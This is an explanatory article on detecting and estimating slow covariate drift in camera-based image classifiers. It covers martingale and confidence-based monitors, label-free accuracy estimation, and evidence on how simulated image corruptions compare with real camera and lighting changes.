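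Confidence scores also shift when the mix of objects changes. If the classifier is less confident about half-ripe tomatoes, a delivery full of them will lower its scores. Ackerman and colleagues don't count a change in the class mix as drift, because it doesn't normally affect accuracy. They also tested a version of their method that compares scores separately for each predicted label, which should make the monitor less sensitive to the mix.

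Confidence may give an earlier warning than accuracy, even when labels are available. In the one-layer example, dimming shrank the average margin well before accuracy fell. Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* that detectors that rely on error rates often miss the early stage of drift, because the data change while the error rate stays the same. They propose an index of prediction uncertainty instead.

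### Telling old pictures from new ones

Another approach is to train a second network to tell old pictures from new ones. If nothing has changed, it can do no better than chance on pictures it wasn't trained on. If it does much better, the pictures must have changed in some way, even if the classifier's confidence hasn't.

*Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a monitor that checks one picture at a time. The method divides the pictures collected so far into an older group, a more recent group and a random held-back set. A small network trains on pairs, one picture from each of the first two groups, to predict which is newer. The monitor then pairs each incoming picture with one from the held-back set and records whether the network identifies the newer one correctly. Afterwards the new picture joins the recent group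 and the network trains a little more, while the classifier stays fixed.

If the network has been right S times in n pairs, the monitor's score is

M = e^S / ((1 + e) / 2)^n

M starts at 1. Each correct answer multiplies it by about 1.46, and each wrong answer multiplies it by about 0.54. Those factors average exactly 1, so if the network is only guessing, the expected value of M after the next picture equals its current value. This property makes M a martingale. By Doob's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never goes negative has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever reaching 100. Luo and colleagues therefore raise an alarm when M reaches 100, which can happen after 13 correct answers in a row. The 1% limit on false alarms covers the whole run, whereas the limit in KS(conf) applies to each batch.

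In a flight simulator test of the monitor, a camera on the outside of a plane photographed the runway as the plane taxied. The network trained on 200 pictures from the normal camera angle, then received pictures from a camera that had been knocked slightly askew. The alarm went off in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 pictures. In 300 other trials with no change, it went off twice, a false alarm rate of 0.67%.

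Each of those pictures came from a different taxi run. This matters because the guarantee assumes that, without drift, the pictures were equally likely to arrive in any order. Frames from a single run are too similar to meet that assumption, and so would be pictures of tomatoes from one delivery. If the packing house used one picture per delivery and received ten deliveries a day, collecting 22 pictures would take about two days. Even then, a change of tomato variety could set off the alarm.

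In tests on CIFAR-10 photographs, the monitor also detected a change in brightness after an average of 17.4 brightened pictures, compared with 177.3 for an older martingale method that measures how unusual each picture is. However, it needed 316 pictures to detect stronger JPEG compression. Each training update in the flight simulator took under two seconds on a laptop, but a microcontroller inside a sealed camera would probably have to send its pictures elsewhere for monitoring.

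An alarm shows that the pictures have changed but not why. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run one monitor on the camera's pictures and another on the system's outputs. If only the pictures change, they suspect the sensor. If the outputs change too, they suspect a new environment. In simulation, their method detected added sensor noise after 14.92 pictures on average, compared with 38.10 for an older method.

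In the packing house, if the pictures changed but the classifier's shares of ripe, unripe and damaged labels stayed steady, that would point to the camera. But once the dim lamp makes the classifier reject more healthy fruit, those shares change too. The diagnosis could then wrongly point to the tomatoes just as the camera fault starts to cause errors.

### Why slow drift is hard to catch

All these monitors compare new pictures with reference pictures, which are hard to choose when drift is slow. In the packing house, average pixel value falls from 120 to 110 over two years, or by about 0.1 a week. If the operator compares 10,000 pictures from this week with 10,000 from last week, the difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so the weekly change is too small to distinguish from noise. The operator could repeat this comparison every week for two years without an alarm while the pictures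 become steadily darker.

Comparing against launch pictures avoids this problem. After one year, samples of the same size would differ by about 5 units, more than 20 times the standard error. But this comparison also detects every other change since launch, such as a new variety of tomato, a new conveyor belt or stronger daylight in summer. Many of those changes may be harmless, and a permanent one will keep setting off the alarm until someone records new reference pictures. If the lamp has faded by then, its dim light becomes part of the new baseline.

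*Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* reports that drift detection has drawn criticism for this kind of window problem, citing *The Window Dilemma* (2026), whose subtitle calls concept drift detection "ill-posed". It also notes that most detectors report when a change happened but not where among the inputs.

More pictures make harmless alarms more common. Sun and Lampert point out that, with enough data, their test will detect any difference in confidence scores. With 100,000 pictures and α = 1%, the threshold falls to 0.005, so a gap of half a percentage point can trigger an alarm. An operator learns more from plotting D over time than from a yes-or-no alarm, because a gap that widens every month suggests a fading lamp or a dirty window, while a sudden jump suggests a new belt or a knock. A grey plate fixed at the edge of the frame would help to distinguish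 changes in lighting from changes in the crop, as long as someone keeps the plate clean.

Luo and colleagues designed their monitor for gradual change and tested it on two examples. When simulated daylight faded, the alarm came on average at 5:12 p.m., while a plane steered by camera began to fail consistently at about 6:20 p.m. In a laboratory test, a robot had to approach a visual target, and the researchers added one white strip to the target after each attempt. The alarm came after 21 attempts and the robot failed after 30. Both changes were still much faster than the fading of a lamp. The robot's target became unusable within 30 attempts, while a camera can take millions of pictures before its lamp fades noticeably.

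The formula for M causes two problems with slower drift. M tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time, so a change that the network recognises in 60% of pairs will usually trigger no alarm. M also tends to shrink while nothing is changing. After 100 pictures without drift, it is typically about 0.000006, and reaching 100 then takes 44 correct answers in a row instead of 13. The operator can restart M at 1 from time to time, but each restart raises the chance of a false alarm by up to 1 percentage point. In the simulator tests, the drift began as soon as monitoring did, so M had no time to shrink.

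### From a detected change to lost accuracy

A monitor may raise an alarm long before the classifier makes more errors. Luo and colleagues see this as an advantage because it leaves time for repairs. They compare gradual drift to a bolt that slowly loosens but works normally until it falls out. But an operator deciding whether to send a technician also needs to know how much accuracy the classifier has lost.

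Decker and colleagues cite proofs that no method can estimate the loss of accuracy without labels if any kind of change is possible. For example, if the tomatoes begin to look more orange, they may be ripe fruit under a yellowed lamp or less ripe fruit under a good one, and the classifier's accuracy differs between the two cases. An estimate without labels therefore needs an assumption about what has changed.

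One method uses the classifier's average confidence as an estimate of its accuracy. This assumes that the confidence is still calibrated, meaning that predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Drift can break this assumption, as in the extreme case of NASNetAlarge, whose average confidence on the random pixels rose above its normal level.

Another method, importance weighting, assumes covariate shift. It scores the classifier on labelled launch pictures but gives more weight to those that resemble the current ones. This works when the current conditions occurred at least occasionally at launch. If every current picture is darker than all the launch pictures, no launch picture is similar enough to use.

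Decker and colleagues use optimal transport to pair each new picture with a labelled picture from launch, making the total difference in pixel values as small as possible. Each new picture takes its partner's label, and the estimated accuracy is the share of the classifier's answers that match these labels.

They prove a limit on the error of such an estimate:

|true loss − estimated loss| ≤ 2ε

Here the loss per picture is at most 1, and ε is the largest possible difference in label probabilities between a scene's old and new pictures. If the drift never changes the correct label, ε is zero and the estimate is exact. But the theorem assumes that the pairing reproduces the true effect of the drift, and real pairings contain mistakes.

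In tests on four datasets of small images, with simulated changes such as brightness, fog and dirt on the lens, more than 85% of the borrowed labels were correct for every change. That may be too imprecise to measure a small drop in accuracy. If a classifier is 90% accurate and 15% of the borrowed labels are wrong, the estimate could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Decker and colleagues don't compare estimated accuracy with true accuracy, so the estimate's actual error could be much smaller than this range allows.

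A change in the mix of tomatoes would add to the error. The tests paired equal numbers of old and new pictures, usually one to one. If 10% of the launch tomatoes were damaged and 20% of the new ones are, at least 10% of the new pictures must get the wrong label.

The method is mainly meant to explain which parts of a change do the harm. It restores different parts of a drifted picture to match the corresponding picture from launch and calculates how much each part contributes to the classifier's estimated loss. Decker and colleagues compared these contributions with the true effect of undoing the change in the same parts. Across the four collections, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.58 for brightness, 0.58 to 0.72 for spatter, which resembles dirt on a lens, and 0.74 to 0.82 for a dotted line drawn across the picture. The method therefore seems better suited to locating harmful specks on a window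 than to explaining the effect of a dimmer lamp, which changes the whole picture.

A simpler approach did much worse. It flagged the pixels whose values had changed significantly and weighted them by how much the classifier relied on them. For brightness, its correlation with the true effect was between −0.04 and −0.01. Identifying which inputs have changed and which ones matter to the classifier may not be enough to estimate how much harm the change does.

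When an operator can measure the drift itself, the labelled pictures from launch allow a more direct estimate of the damage. In the packing house, the grey plate might show that brightness has fallen to 0.92 of its original level, and the belt's edge might show a tilt of 3 degrees. An engineer can apply both changes to the launch pictures and measure the fixed classifier's accuracy on the edited copies. This takes no new labels, but the quality of the estimate depends on how closely the edited pictures match those from the ageing camera.

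## How well simulated drift matches real cameras

If the packing-house engineer edits the launch pictures to imitate two years of dimming and tilt, and the classifier loses 2 points of accuracy on them, the real loss could be larger, because an ageing installation also changes its pictures in ways the edits leave out. A direct test would run the same fixed classifier on edited launch pictures and on labelled pictures from the same camera after it had aged. No published study appears to have done this for slow drift. The available evidence comes from a comparison of simulated and real weather, laboratory experiments that controlled the light and the camera, and field cameras, where many things changed at once.

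### Simulated and real weather

The closest comparison uses street scenes. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests segmentation models, which label every pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. The models were trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, then tested on pictures with simulated corruptions of medium severity and on ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken at night or in bad weather. Performance on the simulated corruptions had a "very strong positive correlation" with performance on the real photographs, and the correlation was even higher for performance under the worst-case corruption.

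*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a wider benchmark, makes the same comparison and also pairs particular corruptions with the real conditions they imitate, such as changed lighting with night. Those correlations were also positive. Both papers conclude that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions.

A correlation is not enough to support that conclusion for an operator. Suppose three models score 80%, 70% and 60% on edited pictures and 60%, 40% and 20% on real ones. The correlation is perfect, and the best model on edited pictures is also the best on real ones. But someone who relied on the edited pictures would expect 80% from that model and get 60%. Some models may also be better than others at everything, which would produce a correlation even if the simulated damage looked nothing like real damage. The result is a good reason to use simulation to choose between models, but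 it is much weaker evidence of how long the chosen model will stay accurate. It also concerns the effect of weather on segmentation, not the effect of ageing equipment on classification.

### Real light and real camera settings

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) changed the lighting and camera settings instead of editing the pictures. In a completely dark room, they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 categories on a large screen and photographed each one many times. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off, varied the camera's ISO, shutter speed and lens opening, and also took shots with automatic exposure. The resulting collection, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

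A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps have a limited effect on how it looks. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, with subjects that only reflect light. It has 192,000 photographs based on 1,000 original pictures, taken under six lighting conditions. For each picture and lighting condition, the test sets of both collections contain 27 shots with manual settings and five with automatic exposure.

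The twelve fixed models in the 2025 paper had accuracies between 86.0% and 94.9% on the original digital pictures. With automatic exposure, they scored between 32.1% and 84.3% on ImageNet-ES and between 17.6% and 62.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The table shows how accuracy depended on how the camera settings were chosen.

| Choice of settings | ImageNet-ES, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-ES, average of 12 models | Diverse, ResNet-50 | Diverse, average of 12 models |
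|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 32.1% | 59.8% | 17.6% | 34.2% |
| Random setting | 50.4% | 65.6% | 12.0% | 21.4% |
| Best single setting for all pictures and models | 49.5% | 73.4% | 38.2% | 58.3% |
| Shot with the highest confidence | 78.6% | 85.6% | 43.3% | 59.8% |
| Best shot for each picture, chosen using the labels | 92.4% | 95.4% | 63.1% | 77.3% |

These losses are much larger than those from moderate brightness edits. OpenCLIP-b, a relative of the CLIP models in the brightness experiment, fell from 94.3% on the original pictures to 66.1% on ImageNet-ES and 38.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, both with automatic exposure. In the brightness experiment, CLIP-ViT-B/16 lost only about 5 points when its pictures were dimmed to a quarter of their original brightness. The tasks differ, since the ImageNet-ES tests had 200 categories and the brightness experiment had ten. But real photographs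 also have noise, blur, uneven light and a change of tint, none of which a brightness factor reproduces.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from something other than lighting and camera settings. Every photograph is of another picture, and photographing a screen can itself lower accuracy. Measuring that effect separately would require a reference shot under ideal conditions. In ImageNet-ES, the automatic setting did worse than a random one on average, perhaps because the dark area around the screen led the camera to overexpose it. In ImageNet-ES Diverse, where the subjects didn't emit light, automatic exposure did better than random settings.

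The changes are also far larger than those from an ageing lamp. Exposure rises by a factor of more than 160,000 from the darkest to the brightest of the 27 manual settings. Even the smallest step, from one lens opening to the next, changes the light about threefold, while the packing house loses about 17% of its light in two years. ImageNet-ES shows that real image capture can badly reduce a classifier's accuracy, but it doesn't show how accuracy changes as a light slowly dims.

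### Choosing better settings

The confidence row in the table comes from the Lens method. It photographs the scene with several camera settings, runs the classifier on every shot and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. It needs no labels and doesn't change the classifier. Compared with automatic exposure, Lens raised average accuracy by about 26 points on each collection. The largest gain the paper reports, 47.58 points, is for a single model and is measured against random settings.

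The row below it is less realistic. It counts a picture as correct if any of its 27 shots is classified correctly, so the model gets 27 chances, some of which may succeed by luck. That helps explain how ResNet-50 could score 92.4% on the photographs but only 86.0% on the originals.

Lens takes 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 shots, which is too slow for objects in motion, such as a tomato on a conveyor belt. A version that used only the fastest settings took 0.16 seconds. With a ResNet-18, it was as accurate as the full version on ImageNet-ES, but on ImageNet-ES Diverse its accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 34.6% for the full version. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a badly calibrated model may assign high confidence to the wrong shot.

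The best single setting, a more useful comparison for a camera above a belt, beat automatic exposure by about 14 points on ImageNet-ES and 24 on ImageNet-ES Diverse. An engineer could look for such a setting before launch by photographing the same labelled tomatoes at several exposures, then repeat the search when the lamp has faded.

### Do remedies for simulated damage work on real photographs?

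If edited pictures resemble real ones, a method that helps with edited pictures should also help with real ones. Training on edited pictures seems to help with both. A version of ResNet-50 trained with the augmentation methods AugMix and DeepAugment scored 53.2% with automatic exposure on ImageNet-ES, compared with 32.1% for the ordinary version. On ImageNet-ES Diverse it scored 36.2%, compared with 17.6%. This version had also trained on a larger collection of pictures, which may explain part of the gain.

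When Baek and colleagues added real variations in light and camera settings to existing augmentations in their 2024 experiments, the model became more robust on both ImageNet-ES and the simulated damage in ImageNet-C. The real and simulated images therefore have something in common, although each kind contains changes that the other lacks.

Recalculating a network's normalisation statistics helped Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 on the simulated damage in ImageNet-C, but had less consistent results on real photographs. It lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 39.2% to 34.2% on ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure, but raised accuracy from 13.1% to 20.0% on ImageNet-ES Diverse. The experiments used different networks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a developer who tested the correction only on simulated damage could make a real system worse.

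### Automatic settings on a still scene

A real camera can also change its pictures when nothing in front of it has changed. Paul, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating*, pointed a network camera at motionless models of people and cars and counted how many of them YOLOv5, an object detector, found in each frame. They measured the change between successive frames as

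F2 = |d_i − d_(i+1)| / n

Here d_i is the number of objects correctly detected in frame i, and n is the true number. A second measure, F10, uses the difference between the highest and lowest counts in ten consecutive frames. Both measures should be zero on a still scene. The table shows the largest values as the researchers removed two outside causes of variation.

| Conditions | Largest F2 | Largest F10 |
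|---|---|---|
| Compressed video, fluorescent light | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Uncompressed frames, fluorescent light | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| Uncompressed frames, flicker-free light | 8.7% | 13.0% |

The researchers suspected that the camera's automatic exposure and gain caused the remaining variation. They couldn't read the values the camera used for each frame, but they could cap the exposure time. Lowering the cap from 1/4 to 1/120 of a second reduced the largest F2 from 13.0% to 8.7%. Fluctuations also appeared with other detectors and cameras. Under the same controlled conditions, the largest F2 was 13.1% on one camera and 4.4% on another.

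The evidence for the cap's effect is weaker than these percentages suggest. They are consistent with a scene of about 23 objects, where the worst jump would have fallen from three objects to two. The statistical test compared average detection counts, not the size of the fluctuations. The researchers' explanation that automatic exposure causes the fluctuations is plausible, but the experiment gives stronger evidence that the fluctuations exist than it does for their cause.

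Paul and colleagues argue that the edits in ImageNet-C differ from the changes a camera makes when it adjusts itself. A standard drift sequence has only one edited picture of each tomato per step, so it leaves out the jitter these adjustments cause between frames. Over thousands of tomatoes, the jitter should mostly average out and hardly affect a measured trend. It matters more for individual tomatoes with margins close to zero, since two nearly identical frames may get different labels. As drift shrinks the margins, more tomatoes should fall into this group.

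Accuracy can also vary widely over a single day. In *Enhancing Video Analytics Accuracy via Real-time Automated Camera Parameter Tuning* (2021), a camera ran for 24 hours with its default settings. Its average score for detecting people varied by up to 38% between four periods of the day, even though the automatic settings were on. A yearly test at noon would not reveal this variation. If one year's test were at noon and the next at dusk, the operator could mistake the difference for the camera's ageing.

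### Two years of trail-camera pictures

Field studies cover longer periods but make it harder to isolate the camera's effect. *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* describes two networks, one for daytime pictures and one for night-time pictures, that detect whether an animal is in view at a watering fountain. Researchers at Texas Tech University and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department trained the networks on pictures from July 2017 and later tested them on pictures from 2019. The table gives their accuracy in 2019 and the change from the original test.

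| Network | Pictures with animals labelled correctly | Empty pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 81.4% (down 5.4 points) | 77.7% (down 19.8 points) |
| Night | 94.8% (down 4.2 points) | 95.8% (down 0.1 points) |

The day network had started to label empty scenes as containing animals. The researchers attribute this to changes in the background, such as new vegetation and moved rocks, and the night results support that explanation. At night, an infrared flash washes out most of the background, and the night network recognised empty scenes almost as well as before. A badly soiled lens would probably have affected both networks.

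This doesn't rule out a contribution from the cameras. Night pictures have almost no colour, so a yellowed window wouldn't show in them. A slipped mount would move the background in daytime pictures and might be mistaken for a change in the scenery. The researchers' index of background change is designed to ignore brightness and contrast, so it couldn't detect a darker picture either. The cameras also recorded for only seven days at a time in May, June and July, which is much less use than a camera gets in two years above a conveyor belt. It isn't possible to tell from the study how many of the 19.8 points, if any, came from the cameras.

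### Eight months at a harbour

The Long-term Thermal Drift dataset comes from a single fixed camera at the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, that records heat instead of visible light. For *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues collected 298 hours of video across eight months of the year, along with weather records. They trained two detectors to find people in images from February and tested them on images from three other months. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and reflect both missed people and false detections.

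| Detector | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The recordings run from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021, so the August pictures were taken about six months before the February ones used for training. The January to August scores therefore compare seasons and don't track how a detector's accuracy changes over time after training.

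In thermal images, people who look lighter than the ground in cold weather may look darker than it in warm weather. This is a real covariate shift, but it comes from seasonal changes in the temperature of the scene, not from wear in the camera.

The researchers checked whether the detectors' performance on individual pictures was related to the weather, the time of day and the amount of activity. Temperature and humidity had the clearest relationship with performance, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.46. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship accounts for only about 7% to 21% of the variation. The rest can't be attributed to the camera, because the records don't include the condition of the lens or sensor. Each detector was also tested on only 100 pictures a month.

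The same seasonal change barely affected another network, which predicted each frame from the previous four. Its error was 0.0007 in January, 0.0006 in April and 0.0007 in August. The error of a simpler network, which compressed and rebuilt single pictures, rose from 0.0042 in the January test to 0.0147 in the August test. A measured change in the pictures is therefore a poor guide to a model's loss of performance unless the test uses that model.

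Nikolov and colleagues also write that simulated shifts don't always match real ones. They don't test this by simulating the harbour's seasons, but someone could try with their data.

### Animals at 546 fixed cameras

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition Over Time* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers 546 wildlife cameras, each followed for at least six months. The study used BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures and text about living things. Without training on a camera's own pictures, the model scored above 90% at 161 sites and between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

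These scores are averages over the whole recording period at each site, so they don't show whether accuracy fell as the cameras aged. A smaller experiment tested this more directly. At eight sites with more than a year of pictures, the researchers updated the model for part of the period, froze it and tested it on later pictures.

| Share of the period used for updates | Accuracy on later pictures |
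|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| 25% | 73.1% |
| 50% | 77.8% |
| 75% | 82.7% |
| 100% | 84.9% |

More local training generally helped, but the rows don't isolate the effect of drift, because a model frozen later had more training pictures and was also tested on a different set of future pictures.

The researchers gave every species equal weight in the score, which limits the effect of changing animal numbers on the test. They also cropped each picture to the area around the animal, which removes much of the background. These steps reduce influences other than the camera but don't eliminate them, because the species present still changed from month to month. The two most common species also made up about 71% of a site's pictures on average, which left few examples of the others for training.

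At 20 representative sites, a model trained only on earlier pictures averaged 82.2% on later ones, while a model trained on pictures from the whole period averaged 90.4%. The 8-point difference includes the effects of new backgrounds, different animals, any change in the camera and the second model's larger training set. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to changes in species and backgrounds, but they have no measurements of dirt, lens ageing or camera position that could isolate the effect of camera changes, and the orchard insect photographs have the same problem.

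### A sudden change of equipment

Images sometimes change because a camera is replaced rather than because it ages. In 2015, scientists photographed the floor of the Peru Basin on three dives with a towed camera and on a fourth with an underwater robot that carried a different camera and lens. Researchers trained networks to recognise the animals in the pictures. For four classes with equal numbers of examples, they measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier makes no errors.

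A network trained on some of the robot's pictures scored 0.87 on others from the same dive, while one trained only on the three towed-camera dives scored 0.68. This loss of 0.19 was larger than the losses of 0.02 to 0.10 on the towed-camera dives when networks were trained on other dives. Adding about a fifth of the robot's pictures to the towed-camera training set raised the score on the robot's pictures to 0.81.

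Besides carrying a new camera, the robot stayed 4.5 to 7 metres above the seabed, compared with about 1.6 to 3.3 metres for the towed camera, and moved more than five times as fast, which added motion blur. The experiment can't separate the effects of height and speed from those of the camera and lens. A similar mix of changes occurs when a packing house replaces a broken camera with a newer model and mounts it slightly higher. A simulation based on pictures the old camera took at launch would then no longer describe the system.

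### Isolated changes and combined ones

A simulation can isolate one cause and be repeated exactly, which none of these field studies can do. The trail-camera pictures show a loss of 19.8 points, but not how much of it a cleaner lens or a straighter mount would have prevented.

Field pictures contain smears, partial shadows and extra noise all at once, and no edit to the whole frame, even of raw sensor readings, reproduces that mixture. Simulated accuracy losses are therefore probably too small for many installations. But they can also be too large if the simulation adds black corners, exaggerated colours or brightness changes that automatic exposure would have corrected.

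An engineer can check the simplest edits without waiting for the equipment to age. In the packing house, the engineer would photograph several hundred tomatoes, put a neutral grey filter over the lamp to remove 17% of the light, and photograph the same tomatoes again. The engineer could then compare the classifier's accuracy on the second set with its accuracy on edited copies of the first. Tilting the camera by 3 degrees would test the rotation edit in the same way, and using the filter and the tilt together would test whether the edits capture their combined effect.

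Dirt and ageing take longer to check. The engineer could keep 500 painted model tomatoes in a dark cupboard and photograph them at launch and every six months, so that the labels and the mix of classes stay the same. Suppose that after two years the classifier gets 91% right on launch pictures edited to match the measured dimming and tilt, but only 86% right on new photographs. If 30 models went from right to wrong between the two sets and 5 went from wrong to right, the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the edits would have failed to reproduce a real loss in accuracy. Cleaning the window and photographing the models again would show how much of the loss came from dirt.
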